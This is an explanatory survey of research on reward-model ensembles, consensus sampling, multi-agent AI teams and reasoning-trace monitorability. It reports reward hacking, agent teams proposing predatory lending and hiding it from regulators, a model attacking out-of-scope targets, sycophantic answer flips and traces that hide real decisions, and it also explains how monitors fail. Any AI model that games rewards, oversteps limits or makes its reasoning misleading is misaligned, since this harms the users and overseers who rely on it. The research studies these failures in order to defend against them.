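The longest-running test of these ideas concerns reward models. During training, a language model can find answers that a reward model overrates, and it will then produce more of them. Beyond some point, the reward keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. An obvious remedy is to use several reward models, in the hope that if one overrates an answer, the others won't.

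*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five small reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, so the researchers could see when real quality began to fall. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (half the variance in this example).

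| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 7, 7, 2 | 6.4 | 2 | 3.9 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean prefers A, although one judge thinks it is terrible. The two cautious rules prefer B.

When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to any over-optimisation. Taking the mean led to it only when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated the rest. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

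Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch and built five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the outputs of a model trained to score highly on one of them. Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different original models. In one summarisation test, using such an ensemble to pick the best of many answers beat the unoptimised model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from one original model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

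Even the more diverse ensembles had weaknesses that every member shared. A model trained to be helpful began writing about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. When the reward was for quality, summaries doubled in length. When it was for factual accuracy, they became short and dropped their numbers, since a summary with little information contains few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the outputs so far from anything the reward models had seen that all of them erred in the same direction.

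These experiments used small models from 2023, but later work with newer models found the same pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a solution to a school mathematics problem was the average confidence of four different language models that it was right. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared mistake

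Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit mathematically. Leaving aside fixed differences between judges, each judge's score has three parts:

score = true quality + error shared by all judges + this judge's own error

Averaging reduces only the judges' own errors. The expected disagreement among J judges is

(J − 1)/J × variance of a judge's own error

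Disagreement measures only the kind of error that averaging removes. Suppose five judges all give a proposal 9 out of 10. It may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may have added four points for its confident tone. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the scores, such as an answer someone can check.

Searching harder for a high score makes the problem worse. If the average error follows a bell curve with variance v, and the system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, then the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most this much on average:

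√(2 × v × ln K)

With one judge, an error variance of 1 and 32 answers, the limit is about 2.6. An unlimited number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would reduce v to 0.5 and the limit to about 1.9. But if the system then searches through 12,500 answers, the limit rises to about 3.1. Enough extra search can therefore cancel the benefit of any number of extra judges. (These are upper limits, so the actual errors may be smaller.)

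Afrin and Shihab also ran a test with real judges on 120 school mathematics problems. With five judges instead of one, the share of correct answers selected rose by 2.8 percentage points, and no weighting scheme clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right, so the result is weak evidence about stronger systems.

A shared error can do more damage in training than its size suggests. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other language models as judges. The judges were doubtful about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, and one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about them in the training set. After training, one of the models refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, on questions that weren't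 in the training set. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got nearly all of them right.

Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five hardly helped. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two trained models lost 85% and 95% of the category. When correct answers were instead rejected at random, at a rate that made the models abstain equally often, the models lost only 19% and 50%. The difference didn't show up in their overall accuracy or abstention rates.

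The judges' doubt was about facts, but a shared moral prejudice might spread in the same way. If five judges were all slightly biased against experimental drugs, a model might learn to reject every early trial. This is a guess. Yue and Vance tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the test couldn't settle the question. However, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that judges of harmful content also share a blind spot, and it recommends audits that don't rely on the judges.

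### Answering only where the models agree

Scoring finished answers also misses dangers that don't show in the answer, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a method that never inspects the content. It needs several models for which the probability of producing any given answer can be computed. Someone also has to choose s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm works without identifying which models are safe.

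In each round, it does the following:

1. It picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It asks every model for the probability of that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of them all.
4. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it returns nothing.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models give an answer probabilities of 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%, the two lowest average 1.05% and all three average 1.1%. The algorithm accepts the answer with a probability equal to the first average divided by the second, or about 95%. Now suppose the third model hides a message in its answer and gives that answer a probability of 30%, while the other two each give it 0.01%. The algorithm then accepts it about once in a thousand times.

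The chance of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the chance of returning a particular answer is exactly the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't be higher than its average probability under the safe models. Adding up over all unsafe answers gives at most the safe models' average risk, and R rounds give at most R times as much. If two safe models each produce something unsafe once in a million answers, ten rounds raise the risk to at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

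The drawback is that the system sometimes refuses to answer. How often it refuses depends on the overlap between models. For two models, this is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This limit is 35% for ten rounds and 4% for thirty, but thirty rounds also triple the limit on risk compared with ten. The limit on refusals holds only if most of the models are safe. If only one is safe, the safety guarantee still holds, but hostile models can stop the system from ever answering.

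Overlap is high for short answers. If one model approves the drug trial 70% of the time and another 60%, their overlap is 0.6 for approval plus 0.3 for rejection, or 0.9. For a long text such as a consent form, the overlap may be close to zero, since two models will almost never choose the same words, and the algorithm would then return nothing. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that tosses a coin when every round has failed and sometimes returns one of the rejected answers. This reduces refusals, but Kalai and colleagues' original guarantee doesn't automatically cover those answers.

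In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It refused 37% of the prompts with one round and none with four. The test was easy because the unsafe source gave its own pictures a probability of 100%, which made them stand out.

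The method does nothing about flaws that the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a weakness planted in one model than against prompts that trick many models at once. It also discards good answers that only one model would give, which they accept because the one brilliant model could also be the malicious one. This could be a serious drawback for values. If two of three models had learned the same prejudice and the third rejected it, the algorithm would tend to suppress the third model's view, just as it would suppress a hidden message.

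### What happens when a team divides the work

With reward models and consensus sampling, several models judge one complete answer. In practice, teams of agents usually split up a job instead. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested how dividing work this way affects the agents' values. Their main experiments compared a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent with a team of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

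In ten of the twelve tasks, the team was a consultancy answering a client's request. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. Each request came from a real case in which a US federal agency had punished a company, for example over emissions tests or discriminatory lending, so each offered a tempting way to profit from wrongdoing. Seven language models graded the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics rubric was based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave.

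The other two tasks were software projects with measurable results. One system recommended 50 news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

On average, the teams did better at business and worse at ethics than single agents. In one scenario, a bank wanted more profit from its loans, and its data showed that poor and minority customers were the most profitable because they refinanced often and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer products. A team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and designing loans that would keep them borrowing, and planned how to document the strategy in case regulators asked. According to Shen and colleagues' blog post about the study,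 the single agent averaged 10 out of 100 for business and 100 for ethics in this scenario, while the team averaged 80 and 35.

Refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics. On the original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the consultancy tasks, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every refusal.

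The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from. They asked the raters to judge what would happen if someone carried out the plan, and to give no credit for careful wording. The raters gave single agents an average of 72 out of 100 and teams 38. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an expert in ethics, but the gap is too large to attribute to the automatic graders.

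### How the teams lost sight of ethics

The transcripts suggest that when a manager divided a task into narrow jobs, agents tended not to apply ethical limits that weren't in their job descriptions. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches just did their assigned work.

The agents who did object often had no effect. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped including them in the conversation. In the software teams, the problem was excessive politeness. One agent wrote a script that favoured misinformation, and a colleague who had built a more balanced system approved it when asked.

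In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote ranking code that gave articles higher priority the more likely they were to be false. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. The ranking could be a simple programming error, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some ethical failures may be failures of coordination, but the cause makes little difference to the people reading the news.

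The results depended heavily on the model. The table shows the team's average score (out of 100) minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | −48.3 | −4.5 | +55.0 | +6.2 |
| News recommendations | −14.2 | −14.2 | +8.7 | +9.8 |
| Sepsis treatment | −15.4 | −0.7 | +16.3 | +1.3 |

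With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed in two of the three settings. In the third, news recommendations, single agents and teams became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Most of the teams' business advantage disappeared along with the ethics gap, which suggests that much of that advantage had come from proposals the single agent wouldn't make.

Sonnet 4, an older Claude model, had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models had small gaps or none. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and scoring with a rubric based on OpenAI's published specification showed differences in only some scenarios. Teams of GPT-5-mini often did worse at business than a single agent because they couldn't reliably send emails in the right format. Teamwork can lower a model's standards only if the model has some to begin with and is skilled enough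 to work in a team.

### Several voices in one context or in several?

In this study's consultancy tasks, both the single agent and the team had several viewpoints, so the results don't show that a system with one viewpoint has better values than a system with several. The single agent's instructions listed the roles in the organisation and told it to simulate a deliberation among the members of a consulting agency before writing its report. It kept the viewpoints in one context, along with the client's whole request, while the team spread them over several contexts.

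This difference is consistent with the failures in the transcripts. When all the information is in one context, a simulated financial analyst can't drop an objector from its mailing list, or work on the projections without having seen what the loans are for. The study is therefore evidence against dividing a moral decision among agents that each see only part of it, and much weaker evidence against internal pluralism.

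It also doesn't show that the simulated deliberation helped. To test that, the researchers would have needed another single agent that wrote its proposals without simulating a deliberation. The two software tasks don't test this, because in them the researchers compared a team with one ordinary coding agent. The team members also had different jobs, not different values, so none of them had a standing duty to speak for the borrowers.

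Another experiment tested whether more voices might give an attacker more to appeal to. Shen and colleagues built 90 consultancies that varied in size, structure and the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics. Size and structure made little difference, but adding even a few of these agents to an otherwise normal team lowered its ethics scores without a matching gain in business. The organisation didn't require a vote, so the honest majority didn't outvote them, and the agent who wrote the proposal could use whatever arrived by email.

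### Discussion can change moral judgements

Discussion can change a group's values even when every agent sees the whole problem. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to harm someone for the greater good. Two or three copies of the model then discussed the same dilemma for up to six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. Finally, each copy reflected in private.

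After discussion, the models rated harm as more acceptable in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds of a rating above any given level rose by about 80%. All six models shifted this way, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

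The whole group's ratings moved in one direction, whereas averaging out random errors would only have made them less scattered. Conformity alone doesn't explain the shift either, because the copies started with the same average opinion and had no more reason to conform upwards than downwards. Longer reflection might explain part of it, since the comparison model gave its rating without six rounds of discussion.

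Human groups shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a human study that attributes this shift to greater attention to consequences, but they think the models' reasons vary, with some becoming more impartial and others more willing to break rules. Their evidence for this is hard to interpret because the text reports that groups became more impartial overall, while the table of results for each model, as labelled, shows impartiality falling in five of the six.

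Whether the shift is an improvement depends on one's moral views. A utilitarian might welcome it. But a hospital that approved one copy of the model's judgement after testing it would get a different judgement from three copies in discussion. Taking a vote on their separate answers would avoid this, though the hospital would lose any good arguments the discussion might have produced.

### Why a developer might want one stable character

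In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for a stable character. Claude may adapt its tone or play a part, as an actor would, but its underlying values should stay the same. It should resist attempts to unsettle them through role-play, persistent pressure or the suggestion that it has a different "true self".

That last tactic works if a user can persuade a model that its caution belongs to only one of several selves, and then ask to speak to a different one. The rule under which any one voice can approve has this weakness. A stable character is meant to remove it by having the same values decide, however many parts the model plays.

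Anthropic's preference doesn't require a single moral theory. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to take disagreement between ethical views seriously. A single character can do that, just as a doctor can feel torn between a patient's wishes and the risk of harm without becoming two people. In the drug trial, such a system could set out the strongest cases for approval and for rejection. But if a user asked it to let the bolder voice decide, it would still weigh both cases.

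## Is a reasoner with several voices easier or harder to oversee?

When the hospital's system recommends approving the drug trial, the board may also want to read the reasoning. A trace with several voices might contain an argument for approval, an objection based on the two liver deaths, a reply, and then the same objection again. Whether this makes the system easier to oversee depends on testable claims.

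| Why it might be easier | Why it might be harder | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The voices write their objections down | There is more text to read | Compare how often overseers catch problems in dialogue and in monologue |
| Disagreement warns of error | A stated objection need not affect the action | Check whether answers are wrong more often after a disagreement, and whether deleting an objection changes the answer |
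| Dialogue marks its turns clearly | Readers can't tell which voice decides | Ask overseers to predict the decision from the trace |

Shu and colleagues expect dialogue to make reasoning easier to interpret, but no study appears to have compared how well overseers can monitor dialogue and monologue on the same tasks. The evidence is indirect and comes from research on repeated samples, ordinary reasoning traces and staged debates.

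### Does disagreement warn of error?

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between a model's sampled answers to detect "confabulations". These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model may give a different one next time. Counting different answers doesn't work well for free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but mean the same thing.

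Their method groups the answers by meaning first. The software draws several samples, usually ten, and a language model checks whether one answer implies another and the other way round. If both hold, the two answers go into the same group. In the simplest version, the software then calculates

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of samples in one group. Suppose someone asks which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six samples give the right answer, G12C, and four give G12D. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten samples mean G12C, it is zero, however differently they put it. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would produce an entropy of 2.3 in both cases.

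Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Entropy without the grouping reached 69%, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 70%. The open models they used had at most 70 billion parameters and are now old.

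Grouping samples by meaning requires judgement about which differences matter. For a question about when a television service had launched, some samples gave the year and others the exact date. The software put them in different groups and raised a false alarm.

The method can also check longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. An overseer could check a reasoning trace this way, for example by testing whether the model gives the same number of liver deaths each time.

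But semantic entropy measures only how much a model's answers vary. A model that always answers G12D scores zero, just like one that always answers G12C. The measure can therefore detect a model's random errors but not its systematic ones, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

This blind spot can be large. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often all the samples had the same meaning on questions that models had answered with false information. The share ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. On six of the seven datasets, token probabilities still showed more uncertainty about unanimous wrong answers than about unanimous right ones, so they could help catch some of these errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets were wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination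 Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions vary their answers too little even when they are uncertain, which may partly explain the unanimous errors. Reasoning may make the problem worse, since Althoubi found that it makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

Voices in one trace are a different case because they aren't separate samples. An objection from one of them is a useful warning only if it appears more often when the answer is wrong. Suppose the hospital's system is wrong in 10% of its recommendations, and a serious objection appears in 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. A recommendation with an objection is then wrong about 31% of the time, so the board should look at it closely. But if designers reward the system for disagreeing with itself, it could learn to object in every trace. A recommendation with an objection would then be wrong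 only 10% of the time, the same as the overall rate, and the objection would provide no information.

Even doubt that was not rewarded may be only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In the traces that Nyandwi and colleagues examined, it seemed to be a better indicator of hard questions than of wrong answers.

### What makes a trace worth reading?

Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces may be monitorable. On hard tasks, a model needs to write out its intermediate steps to finish the task. On easier tasks, it may still write out its reasoning from habit, which is less reliable.

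Some of the dialogue in a trace with several voices may be necessary, and some may be habit. If the system can work out the trial's expected benefits and harms only step by step, that calculation has to appear somewhere in the trace. A second voice that comments on the calculation might be optional, and if so, the board could infer very little from its silence.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that monitorability is fragile. Training that directly shapes a trace, for example to make it shorter or fit a certain style, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Teaching a model to imitate dialogues shapes the trace directly too. Dialogue that emerges when a model is rewarded only for correct answers avoids that particular pressure. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising the reasoning, though, since it might also make a model reason more safely.

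OpenAI has measured monitorability with thirteen evaluations. In some of them, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer. The score, which Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced, is

monitorability = (share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone)

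A monitor that flags 90% of the first kind and leaves 95% of the second alone scores about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most leading models of the time were fairly monitorable. Monitors that read the traces did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer traces were easier to monitor. So the extra text in a dialogue need not be a problem for an automated monitor. It would probably help only if the voices added reasoning instead of repeating one another.

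People may find long traces harder to oversee. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in reasoning traces complained that the traces were too long, repetitive and poorly structured. They also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning corrected itself or branched, which a dialogue is likely to do often. Clear turns might make a dialogue easier to follow, but nobody has tested whether they would make up for the extra length.

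Overseers can also ask questions afterwards. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, improved monitoring, particularly when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the model's replies as well as the replies themselves. The hospital's board could ask which objection, if any, had changed the recommendation.

More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra can complete many more tasks without any written reasoning, which weakens the first of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons. OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the decline in monitorability. It also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. If a model like this can decide about the drug trial before it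 writes anything, it doesn't need any of the voices in its trace to reach its decision.

### Does the written argument decide the answer?

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Wenkai Li, Fan Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces show when a model reaches its answer. After each step of a trace, they used the model's internal activations to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if this probability was above 30%, then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

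Alignment is the share of steps at which a model's internal commitment and its written trace agree on whether it has settled on an answer. For example, if a model commits internally at step 2 of a ten-step trace but first writes the answer at step 8, the two disagree at steps 2 to 7 and agree at the other four, so alignment is 40%. Across nine open models and seven tests, average alignment was 61.9%. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model's internal commitment was barely changing while the trace still read like deliberation.

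Much of this text seems to have had no effect on the answer. Replacing it with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when the researchers cut a trace off at one of these seemingly ineffective steps than when they cut it off at a random step. But such steps are hard to recognise by reading, since three language models that read only the text put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category.

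The 61.9% figure is less reliable than the results of the replacement and cutting experiments. On MMLU-Pro, alignment was 90% for the Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but 19% for the 14-billion version. It's hard to see why only the middle-sized model would reason so differently, so the measure may be partly responsible. The measure also counts an answer as reached once it appears in the text, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. This would be a serious problem in a dialogue, where voices often name rival answers early.

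Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about late objections. In the drug trial, "But what about the liver deaths?" might look like serious reconsideration even though the system has already settled on approval. Researchers could check this with the replacement experiment, by replacing the objecting voice's turn with something irrelevant and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

A model can even learn a convincing form of reasoning that doesn't fit the problem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. All the training examples had valid reasoning traces, but on the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces passed every check of format and arithmetic, and failed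 only when the program compared them with the structure of the problem.

In another version, the researchers paired each training problem with the trace from a different problem. This model never produced a valid trace, but it solved about 82% of problems like those in its training, mainly because it could solve the short ones. These models had only 124 million parameters, so the numbers don't apply to modern systems. But a model trained on example dialogues could similarly learn to produce turns and objections without using them to reach its answers.

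A model can also discuss a limit in its trace and then ignore it. OpenAI's system card reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security challenges. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to tempt the model, Astra considered in every trace which targets were in scope, but often attacked others anyway. Stating the limit more explicitly reduced such attacks from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500, so a clear instruction restrained the model far more than its own deliberation did. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and it might behave differently in a real one. In Shen and colleagues' teams, other agents ignored the objectors, whereas Astra raised the issue itself and went ahead.

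### When the trace is right and the answer is wrong

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Yubo Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) examines how models respond when a user keeps challenging a correct answer. After answering a question, a model faced eight rounds of pressure, such as expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions, with no new evidence. Qwen3-32B then read the trace from the first round in which the final answer became wrong and identified the answer the trace had reached. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B's own traces and answers, with reasoning switched on and off.

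| Test | Reasoning | Flip rate | Trace still correct at first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

With reasoning on, the model gave in less than half as often. On the first two tests, it still reached the correct answer in its trace in about half the cases where it gave in. In one example, a user asked only "Are you sure?" The model worked through the options again in its trace and concluded that C was correct, but gave D as its final answer.

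The samples are small, with 67 first flips on general knowledge and 40 on MMLU-Pro when reasoning was on. Qwen3-32B also judged its own traces, but its labels seem sound. When GPT-4o read 100 traces that Qwen3-32B had marked as correct despite a wrong final answer, it identified the same conclusion in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed about one.

This kind of failure is useful to an overseer because they can notice that the trace and the answer don't match without knowing which is right. Correcting it is harder. The researchers had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace. On general knowledge, this corrected 13% of the cases it acted on and harmed 56%. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19% and harmed 35%. Yubo Li and colleagues attribute this to the pressured traces, which contained both the right answer and the one the user had suggested.

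A trace with several voices contains rival answers by design. If one voice concludes that the board should approve and another that it should reject, part of the trace will match whatever the system recommends, so an overseer can no longer spot a problem by checking whether the recommendation contradicts the reasoning. A designer could restore this check by requiring the dialogue to end with a clearly marked verdict and the objections the system treats as decisive.

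### Can an overseer tell which voice decides?

Researchers might be able to follow the voices inside the model. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes a method that represents each of several personas as a direction in the model's activations and calculates, at every token, how strongly the activations point in each direction. The resulting curves show which persona dominates at each moment, how often the dominant persona changes, and which one is strongest when the model commits to its answer.

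If a cautious persona's curve was highest until the last paragraph and then dropped sharply, the hospital's board would have reason to ask why. But the strongest persona at the end may not have caused the decision. To test whether it did, researchers would have to weaken that persona's direction and see whether the answer changed.

A designer could also train the trace to reveal the decision. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its trace makes its own output easier to predict. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the reward is

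reward = ln(probability of the output given this trace) − ln(average probability of the output given each of the traces sampled for the same prompt)

Suppose the average probability of "approve" is 60%. A trace that raises it to 90% gets a reward of ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. One that sets out both sides and leaves the probability at 60% gets no reward. This training would therefore discourage a dialogue that ends without showing which side has won. A further penalty for changing which output follows from a given trace discourages the model from developing a private code.

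Anwar and colleagues tested this on a 120-billion-parameter model that they had first trained to reason more briefly. A second model rated the first model's reasoning traces for legibility and coverage, two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Legibility is whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The shorter reasoning had lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings.

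The closest existing test of voices is *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026). It found that training a model on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of various personas lowered its monitorability from 0.94 to 0.68, although nobody had told it to hide anything. Prompts that asked for transparency could recover much of the loss. Each training example used only one persona, so the study doesn't test what happens when several voices disagree.

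### Debate before a judge

Overseers can also set up a disagreement for their own benefit. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. In a toy experiment, the judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two competing debaters picked them.

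Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judges couldn't see. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%.

Much of this benefit may come from the debaters' access to the story. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. On all of them, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when they didn't. All these debaters were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the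 results are limited evidence about judges who face far more persuasive debaters.

A model's private deliberation lacks most of what makes a refereed debate useful to an overseer. In a refereed debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes and an outside judge picks the winner, whereas in a reasoning trace one model writes both sides and picks the winner itself. It can drop a good objection after a weak reply, and nobody is there to ask for a better reply. Good results from refereed debates therefore don't show that internal dialogue makes a system easier to oversee.

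The hospital's board could get some of the same benefit by having a separate instance argue against the system's recommendation before the board decides. Treating the private trace as the debate wouldn't require a second instance, but Korbak and colleagues warn that if people see the traces when they rate a model's answers, their ratings can push the model towards reasoning that looks good to them. The voices might then become more persuasive to the board while revealing less about how the system reached its recommendation.
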